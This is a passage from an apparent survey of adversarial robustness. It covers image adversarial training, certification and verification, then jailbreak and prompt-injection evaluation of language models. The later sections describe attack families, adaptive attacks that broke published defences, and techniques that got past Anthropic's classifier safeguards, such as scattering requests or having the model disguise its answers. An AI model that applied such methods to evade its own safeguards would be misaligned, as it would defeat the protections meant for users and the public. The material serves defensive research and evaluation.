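Training with a single-step attack takes less computation, but at large perturbation budgets the network can overfit to the attack. FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the MIT team's networks learned to handle only those. They had no robustness against PGD and did poorly on clean pictures. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear around each picture, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable choice.

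The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although the same designs were accurate after ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10, the team used seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and trained only on attacked pictures. The design they used reaches 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training. Adversarial training gave these results:

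| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Clean accuracy was therefore about 8 percentage points lower. The network did 4.2 points better against the seven-step attack it had trained on than against a 20-step attack. Some of that gap may be overfitting to the seven-step attack, but a 20-step attack would probably find more errors in any network.

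Many developers now use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean picture to a penalty for any change an attack causes in the model's output. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The extra computation is harder to avoid. The usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

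### What data and scale have bought

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic pictures, one of them is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

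where L is a loss that combines clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The terms with N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. Poorer synthetic pictures raise E.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The earlier network, with 267 million parameters, had reached 70.69%. A network trained entirely on synthetic pictures reached 71.7%. The best network reached 73.71%, and 93.68% on clean pictures, after training on 500 million samples. Although it only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, within a factor of about 40 of the estimated total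 for Llama 7B, a language model.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on this test will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. That is about a billion times the computing their best network used, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. RobustBench has no models from after 2024, so its results can't yet be used to test the prediction.

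To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the picture look like another class. Assuming people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scores 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. Three team members are a very small sample, but invalid pictures are a problem for the benchmark however many people classify them. The attack budget of 8/255 was supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but it apparently fails to do so for about 7% of the test set.

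More data does not guarantee robustness in other settings either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and about 22 billion examples. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, the best model had a failure rate of 9.6% and was trained on 142 million examples. The five models trained on about 22 billion examples had failure rates of 16.7% to 37.5%. The models differ in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. The test is also limited to corruptions that nobody optimised against a particular model.

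### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a robustness certificate for a classifier of any size, but only by changing how the classifier makes predictions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. To classify a picture, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of what is added to each pixel value.

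If an attacker moves the original picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. The share of copies labelled "panda" therefore can't fall very fast. If that share was at least p, then after a change of ℓ₂ length d it is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Panda" is certain to remain the most common answer while this share is above one half. That holds for every change shorter than

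R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. After a change of length 0.3, at least 75% of the copies would still be labelled "panda", and at 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%. This radius assumes the worst case, in which one other class gets the remaining 10%. If no other class can get more than 5%, a more general version of the formula gives R = 0.73.

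Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If the model labelled 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "panda", the lower limit for p would be about 0.897 and the certified radius would be about 0.63. Even if it labelled all 100,000 "panda", the certified radius would be only about 1.9 at this noise level.

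The method doesn't depend on how f works inside, but f must recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on pictures with added noise. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Their best ImageNet results at each radius were:

| ℓ₂ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
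| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and the evaluation used a sample of 500 pictures. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker could raise that share by pushing pictures towards the point where two classes are equally common.

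The radius is also measured in the ℓ₂ norm, so it excludes some changes that are tiny at every pixel. Within 0.64, an attacker could change one number by 163 brightness steps or 1,000 numbers by about five each. But changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour picture by one step gives an ℓ₂ distance of 1.5, which is outside the radius, and the usual ImageNet budget under ℓ∞ allows four steps per number. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, and work on what smoothing can't achieve.

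### Bounding a network's output

To certify an ordinary network without adding noise, a verifier has to calculate how far the network's output can move across the allowed inputs. It does this using the margin, the right class's logit minus another class's logit. If the margin stays above zero for every other class and every allowed input, the predicted label can't change.

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each input number and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and the margin

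m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the method computes a lower bound of −0.5 for m and fails to certify the network. But the two neurons can't both be 1, and m never falls below 0.5.

Linear bound propagation avoids this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels and the sum is 1, so m is at least 0.5.

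In larger networks, even linear bounds are often too loose. Verifiers then use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases. In the earlier example, the second neuron is always zero when x ≥ 0, and the first is always zero when x ≤ 0, so simple intervals prove m ≥ 0.5 in both cases. A complete verifier keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce about 10³⁰. Calculating the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all such problems. Verifiers therefore have a time limit and sometimes return "unknown".

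Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain how this differs from adversarial training:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from bounds

Adversarial training reduces the loss on perturbed inputs found by an attack, which may underestimate the worst-case loss, while certified training reduces an upper bound that may overestimate it. Some of the best methods use a weighted average of the two. Interval bounds currently give the best results in training, even though they are relatively loose. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy and found much less progress in recent years than published comparisons had suggested, especially for larger perturbations.

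### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple program that runs PGD and then calculates bounds, without dividing any problem into cases, solved 1,551.

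| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, while the transformers are hard to verify because they use more complicated functions than ReLU. The percentages also aren't estimates of how many ordinary pictures a verifier could certify, because the designers of several sets removed the easy problems.

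Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. The organisers reject a disputed proof when another program produces a valid counterexample, but the designers of this set had already removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT's perfect score therefore doesn't show that its additional proofs are correct, and it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track, although its two developers built it largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 over two months.

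### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one model, one input and one perturbation budget. Every new picture needs its own certificate, and old certificates no longer apply if the developer retrains the model. A score such as 49% certified accuracy describes a test set, so a user can't tell from it whether the model's answer on the next picture will be both correct and certified.

The proof shows that the label stays the same within the perturbation budget, but the label can still be wrong. If GoogLeNet classified an unaltered panda as a gibbon, a certificate could guarantee that it would do the same for every altered version within the budget. Researchers exclude such cases from certified accuracy by comparing the network's answers with human labels, which are usually missing once a system is in use.

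Even a label that is correct for the original picture may not be correct for every altered picture within the budget. For the 727 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, a classifier with a perfect certificate would have to keep the original label on an altered picture that no longer clearly shows the labeled object. A certificate also does not cover changes outside the budget.

### Certified and measured accuracy

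At the same CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, certified accuracy is far below accuracy measured with attacks. The best certified accuracy among the networks behind one of the competition's problem sets was 35.49%, with 57.19% on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

The 38-point gap is between two different networks, so it does not measure how many successful attacks AutoAttack missed. For the certified network, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.34% of the test set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The network's true robust accuracy must therefore be between 35.49% and 36.83%. Better proofs could add at most 1.34 points, and most of the gap comes from training a network that a verifier can handle. For the network that scored 73.71%, the attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

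Unfinished proofs matter more at a perturbation limit of 2/255. One network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of the images unresolved, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network might therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

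## Testing language models with adversarial prompts

A certificate requires an exact set of allowed inputs and an exact rule for the output. Chatbot developers usually have neither. They want the model never to do certain things, such as explain how to make a chemical weapon, whatever a user types. Researchers test this with adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make the model break one of its rules, and record how often or how quickly these attacks succeed.

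### What changes from images

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of separate tokens, so a small step along the gradient leads to a list of numbers that matches no token. An attack program has to substitute a real token and check whether the attack still works, which makes the search slow. For example, GCG, a widely used attack, needs 256,000 queries to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025).

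Programs such as PGD find adversarial examples for images far more effectively than people can, but people still often do better than programs at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, because only one of them had to succeed in each scenario.

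Text also has no natural perturbation budget. For a photograph, the budget limits changes to the image so that the right answer stays the same. But a rule against giving weapons instructions applies to every prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to, and researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Some successes are still meaningless, because a user who pastes in a forbidden text and gets the model to repeat it has learned nothing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that no agreed standard separates such cases from real attacks.

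Failure is also harder to define for language models than for classifiers. A program can detect a classifier's error by comparing two labels, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Automated attacks therefore aim for a substitute, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help, although a model can agree and then write nothing useful.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to make a chatbot withhold information, because there are many ways to express the same information and a user can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. The problem can look easier in one respect than defending an image classifier. A chatbot only has to withhold certain information in every context, whereas a classifier has to recognise guacamole and also avoid calling a cat guacamole.

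### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and accidents

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get something the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else attacks the user by hiding instructions in text the model will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. The model may then leak the user's data, delete files or send messages the user didn't ask for. Ordinary text can also trigger bad behaviour without an attack. Jailbreak tests are a poor measure of how often that happens, because their prompts are unlike normal use.

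Nasr and colleagues sort attacks into four families by how the attacker finds the prompt. Gradient-based attacks need white-box access. In reinforcement learning attacks, a second language model learns to write prompts by getting a reward when the target fails. Search-based attacks keep the most promising prompts and have a language model vary them. Human attackers mostly rely on trial and error, using role play, persuasion, unusual languages or long conversations. An attacker from any family can learn from each failed attempt and try again.

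### Behaviours, judges and scores

A test of a model's resistance to jailbreaks needs a list of forbidden behaviours, a stated amount of effort for the attacker and a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. It must also count the harmless requests the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and proposed a standard one. It has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images. For an attack that produces N prompts for one behaviour, the attack success rate is

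ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y),

where y is the behaviour, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt xᵢ, cut off after T tokens, and c is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a success and 0 if not. The cut-off matters more than it might seem. With the simple judges that earlier papers used, changing T alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%, so published rates with different cut-offs were not comparable. HarmBench sets T at 512.

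Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges with three kinds of unusual answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and text about a different harmful subject. Many of the judges then in use made mistakes on these answers.

HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models. No attack worked on all the models, and no model resisted all the attacks. Within a family of models, those with 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack as those with 7 billion, but different families varied widely, which suggests that training methods mattered more than size.

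HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do something it should refuse, even if the result is useless, such as a malicious program that doesn't run. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether attacks can overcome a model's refusals, because a more capable model might write a working program, but it is less useful for measuring how much an attacker gains.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured usefulness instead. They had tried to reproduce a paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating questions into Scots Gaelic, and found that most of the answers were empty or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions with answers that people can check. A language model judges each response with the formula

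score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63.

Five people rated 1,361 answers, and each judge's scores were compared with theirs. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the people's average score, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the people's, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for the reverse order.

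| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| GPT-4 Judge, which rates harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

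A judge that checked only for refusals overrated the jailbreaks by almost half the scale, and its ranking tended towards the reverse of the human ranking. Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also make answers worse. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

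Later models show the same effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Disguising the questions and answers with one attack method reduced its score to 32.3%, while another method reduced it only to 49%. Attackers could therefore look for methods that reduce the model's ability less.

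StrongREJECT's rubric was still in use in October 2026. The version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) instructs the judge to choose the higher score when unsure. This rule suits a developer who would rather overestimate a danger, but it could make weak jailbreaks look more effective than they are.

A judge that closely matches human ratings can still give misleading scores. Rando and colleagues note that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence whose filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. People without the relevant expertise also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

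### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 63% after 100, and over 99% after 500. To keep it below 1% after 100 attempts, a developer would have to reduce p to about 0.01%. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report the number of attempts.

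Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate might mean that one forbidden question in 100 always gets an answer and the rest never do, in which case repeating a question would not help. Attackers can also learn from their failures, so later attempts become more likely to work. HarmBench has each model always choose its most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so repeating a prompt may produce a different answer.

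Trying many jailbreaks on each question works better than relying on one. In Souly and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak scored an average of 0.74, but picking the best of the 37 for each question raised the average to 0.95. Errors by the judge may account for part of the increase, since the highest of 37 noisy scores will tend to be too high.

Professional testers use this method too. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a program to send thousands of prompts to a model after it refused to answer. The model eventually gave a detailed answer.

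### Training a model to refuse

A developer's first defence is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals or showing it examples of them. Adversarial training can strengthen this defence, but finding the adversarial prompts is slow. GCG took about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost by keeping a pool of 180 prompts and improving a few of them at each step instead of starting again. Their method, R2D2, minimises the sum of three losses:

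−log(1 − p(target | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + L_SFT

The first loss makes the model less likely to give the answer the attack is designed to elicit, and the second makes a standard refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. Training used eight prompts in each of 500 steps. Finding 4,000 prompts from scratch would have taken over 1,300 hours on one processor, while the whole training run took 16 hours on eight processors.

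GCG succeeded against the model trained with R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in the comparison. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, including some in which a second language model writes the prompts. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model trained without R2D2.

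Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts by changing activations instead of text. It uses the same min-max objective as adversarial training for images, but adds the perturbation δ to the activations at an inner layer. Activations can change gradually, so gradient attacks work again and the developer can limit the perturbation's size with a budget. But it is unclear what that budget means for a user, because it may allow perturbations that no prompt could produce and exclude some that real prompts do produce. Rando and colleagues include this method among defences whose security nobody can quantify formally.

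### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods they chose and tuned for each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One of the 12, Circuit Breakers, works on a model's internals, as latent adversarial training does. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours tested.

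Many of the 12 were defences against prompt injection, and the researchers tested several of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. AgentDojo gives a model simulated tools and tasks, and measures whether the model does the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. An attack's success is easier to judge here than in a jailbreak test, because a program can check whether the model took the forbidden action. The simulation is also a limitation, since adding realistic tasks takes a lot of work.

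AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that change the prompt to emphasise the user's instructions. Nasr and colleagues' search raised those rates to above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the rate from a reported 2% to 96%.

They also tested four detectors, separate models that flag suspicious text. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In this test the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. Another defence, MELON, relied partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge and 95% of the time when the attacker had it.

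These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because different defences faced different tests and attacks. The attacks also had no tight limit on computing power. The experiments were meant to test whether a defence could be broken, and they don't measure how much it would slow down an ordinary attacker.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has developed a defence for a narrower problem, stopping users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. A language model used the list to generate training examples, which other programs translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreaks. They then trained an input classifier to check the user's prompt and an output classifier to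 check the answer token by token as the model writes it. If the output classifier's score goes above a threshold, the answer stops.

The main target was universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get useful answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. A method that works only once is less of a threat, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to complete a dangerous project and could not easily check them.

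Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because a software bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

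The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the team trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the new version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. These figures describe the new version, whereas the evidence from human attackers comes from the prototype.

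Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found ways past this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not check. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt and answer together. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier.

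In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe on the answering model's activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the next stage, and the system combined the two stages' scores for those exchanges.

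The table shows the results of attacks on each version. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with a score at least half that of an unguarded model. Cost is relative to the first system.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
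| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in stages | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly costs less than the first, but it is less certain that it is more robust. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell from about 19 to 5 per million attempts, but the second figure is based on a single success. If both systems had the same true rate and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the underlying model also changed between tests. Even at 5 per million, 100,000 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one serious jailbreak.

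Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first system got it to answer all eight questions at the required level, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got either staged system to do this. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The probe also provides some evidence on Nanda's argument that an extra layer of defence helps only if its mistakes differ from the other layers'. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights using the same data, which could exaggerate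 the benefit, though equal weights did almost as well. The recorded attempts also came from people who were not trying to fool this combination.

### Hours of expert work

Another measure of robustness is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Davies leads the institute's team of attackers, which has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

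The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". The institute's own report more cautiously says that protection varies between models and that the longer times apply to certain kinds of request. Davies gives a comparison in which getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours and getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences between subjects.

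Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering rather than to models becoming more intelligent. General ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, perhaps because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out external classifiers.

More recent results show that strong defences still fail. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

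The 6 hours can't be compared directly with the 7 hours in Davies's talk or the 27 in Anthropic's test, because the subjects, attackers and definitions of success were different. The times also depend on experience, since a team that has broken one system may break a similar one faster. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it until the developer blocks it.

### Whether the tests show progress

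Making attacks take longer is progress against casual users and attackers with little time or skill. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They also question whether progress can be measured reliably. Companies change their models without announcing it, so researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment on the same system. Using several layers of protection and keeping the details secret can reduce harm, but also makes careful outside testing harder.

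They recommend that researchers either demonstrate a clear real-world danger or study a small problem with exact rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. They also discuss the counterargument that the field looks less orderly because it has finally moved from toy problems to real security. That is a fair defence of studying unrestricted attacks, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a new safeguard is better than the last one.

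Outsiders corrected many false claims in image research by breaking more than 50 published defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that this will happen less often for language models, because the models are expensive to run, the attacks are inefficient, and few outsiders have the money or incentive to try. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defences, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several hundred contestants helped them.

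## Why adversarial examples exist

Attacks and certificates measure how easily a network fails, but they do not explain why a change too small to see can make it classify a panda as a gibbon. Interpretability researchers have also worked on this question because it concerns the network's mechanism. The answer affects what a defence can achieve. Better training might remove adversarial examples without reducing accuracy if they come from mistakes in learning, but removing them will reduce accuracy if they come from the same information that makes networks accurate. Researchers have proposed three main kinds of explanation.

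| Account | Why a small change alters the output | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws of learning or geometry | The boundary between classes runs too close to ordinary pictures | The change carries no real information about the wrong class |
| Useful patterns that people do not perceive | Faint patterns predict the class, and an attacker can reverse them | A network can learn about ordinary pictures from the attacks alone |
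| Interference between features in superposition | Small changes to many unrelated features add up in one reading | Less superposition means fewer successful attacks, and the features' directions determine what an attack looks like |

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same network.

### Flaws of learning or geometry

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) discusses several versions of the flaw account. One attributes adversarial examples to the data's large number of dimensions. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture followed a standard normal distribution. A typical picture would be about 55 units from the centre, but if a classifier got just 1% of pictures wrong, at least half of all pictures would be within 2.33 units of an error, wherever the errors were. Researchers have used arguments like this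 to prove that no classifier can be robust on some kinds of data. Real photographs are not spread out in this way, and Ilyas and colleagues object that developers can train reasonably robust classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. This explains why one-step attacks work. However, some adversarial examples exploit places where the network is far from linear, and less linear networks have not proved more robust.

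A third version attributes adversarial examples to overfitting. Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that a model's boundary between classes extends beyond the region where real pictures lie and can pass very close to that region. If so, techniques that prevent overfitting should help, and a perturbation that crosses the boundary should have no meaning outside that model.

Others attribute adversarial examples to a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues described a theoretical case in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55. This explanation is consistent with the gains that Bartoldson and colleagues got from millions of synthetic pictures. It is also compatible with the useful-pattern account, since a network that must ignore some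 patterns gets less information from each picture.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues argue that training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They call such patterns features, though they mean properties of the data and not directions in a network's activations. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a pattern f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if

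E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0,

which means that it still predicts the label after an attacker has done their worst. Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.5. If the budget lets an attacker lower it by 0.2, the pattern is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the pattern now points to the wrong class.

To find out whether adversarial changes contain useful patterns, the researchers ran this experiment:

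1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog.
3. Use PGD to alter the picture, by at most 0.5 under the ℓ₂ norm, so that the network labels it "frog". A person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered picture "frog" and add it to a new training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the new set only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

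They did this once with randomly chosen target classes and once with a fixed rule that, for example, gave every dog the target class "frog". They repeated it on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
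| Altered pictures, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

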